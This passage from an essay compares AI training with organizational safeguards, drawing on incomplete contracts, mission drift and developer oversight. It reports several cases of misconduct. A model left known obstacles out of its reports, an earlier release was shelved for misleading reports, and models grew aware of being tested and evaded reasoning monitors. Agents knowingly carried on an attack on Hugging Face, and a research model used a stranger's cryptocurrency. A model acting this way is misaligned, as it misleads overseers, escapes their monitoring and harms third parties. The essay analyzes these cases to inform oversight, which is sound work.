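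OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Misleading reports were one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Omitting an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1 Astra's problem OpenAI fixed. Still, OpenAI released the new model after its own tests had shown it to be less forthcoming than the one it was replacing.

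Judging each model against the last one can let a standard slip. If each release is allowed to fail 10% more often than the one before, the failure rate can nearly double after seven releases. Mowshowitz makes the related objection that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores are a sign of lost ground. The system card gives this some support, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

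### Filling the gaps in a reward

None of these restraints would be needed if a reward could specify everything the developer wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to employment contracts and other agreements between people. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and that reward functions have the same defect.

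Ideally, an employment contract would specify what the employee should do in every combination of circumstances. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses the economists' term for this, a complete contingent contract. Writing one is hopeless for most jobs, because even 20 yes-or-no circumstances that could affect what the employee should do produce more than a million combinations.

People can work under incomplete contracts because the law and shared norms supply the missing terms. Suppose a lender pays an officer for each new loan, and her contract does not cover forging signatures. She still knows that forgery is illegal, that her employer would object, and that her colleagues would be appalled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could likewise connect an incomplete instruction with the wider rules around it.

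An AI model can have carefully chosen training data, a written constitution and a separate reward for safety, and still fail if it treats anything these don't cover as permitted.

In the attack on Hugging Face, agents often recognized that their behavior was unintended and carried on anyway, which shows that knowing the missing terms isn't enough. The loan officer could lose her job or go to prison for breaking the outside rules. The closest equivalent for a model is a grader that penalizes forbidden methods in training, and OpenAI now plans to use such graders more often.

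### What training adds and what it removes

In some respects, an AI system is more vulnerable than an organization to collapsing toward its most strongly rewarded objective. A bonus changes what a loan officer gains from selling, but she may still believe that advice matters and return to giving it when the bonus ends. Training changes the AI system's own tendencies, which can persist after the reward is removed. When Wang gradually removed the prediction reward from a collapsed agent, the agent didn't recover, and removing the Nerdy reward didn't stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins.

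A model also has no colleagues with different backgrounds. If ten employees each have an independent 20% chance of objecting to a harmful order, there is an 89% chance that at least one will object. If ten copies of one model always react alike, the chance stays at 20%. Real copies vary somewhat. A few agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but hundreds of others carried on, and an agent that refuses can't resign and tell a newspaper what happened.

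Developers, however, have powers that no manager has. They can set the exact weight of each objective, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested four weights on brevity. They can rerun training with one change and compare the results, whereas a charity that has become a bank can't find out how it would have developed as a charity. They can also restore an old version. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model in about 24 hours, while a lender that has lost its socially minded staff may need years to rebuild.

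Cost and timing limit these powers in practice. Researchers can repeat a run with a small model many times, but a company may afford only one run at full scale. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out where the goblins came from. Restoring an old model also loses the new one's improvements, and a developer that has published a model's parameters can't recall downloaded copies.

### The model alone or the model with its developer

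A model in training is more like an employee than a whole organization. Its developer is the organization, so the claim that AI systems lack hiring, identity and governance rests on the wrong comparison. A loan officer doesn't hire her colleagues, write the lender's mission statement or sit on its board, but that doesn't mean the lender has no safeguards.

Most of the organizational restraints exist in some form in AI training once the comparison includes the developer, so the premise that it has no counterparts to them is false. The quality of these counterparts varies. The choice of data and constraints has support from controlled experiments, and release tests have had at least one clear success, but there is less evidence for character and framing.

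The company that trains a model is also at risk of drift. An AI company has two missions, because it has to earn money and make its systems safe. Market pressure can influence which models it builds and releases, and weak governance could affect every later choice of weights, tests and limits in training. The commercial pressure is considerable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Research on mission drift applies more directly to this situation than to anything inside a neural network. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety can sometimes prevail over commercial pressure, though one decision can't show how often it will.

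The model alone is still the right comparison when the developer can't see what the model is doing or can't act in time. A developer has fewer chances to notice a problem and withdraw the model when it is an agent working for hours with access to other people's systems than when it is a chatbot answering one question at a time. OpenAI took about three months to discover that its research model had used a stranger's cryptocurrency. When the model did so, only any restraint it had learned in training could have protected the wallet's owner.
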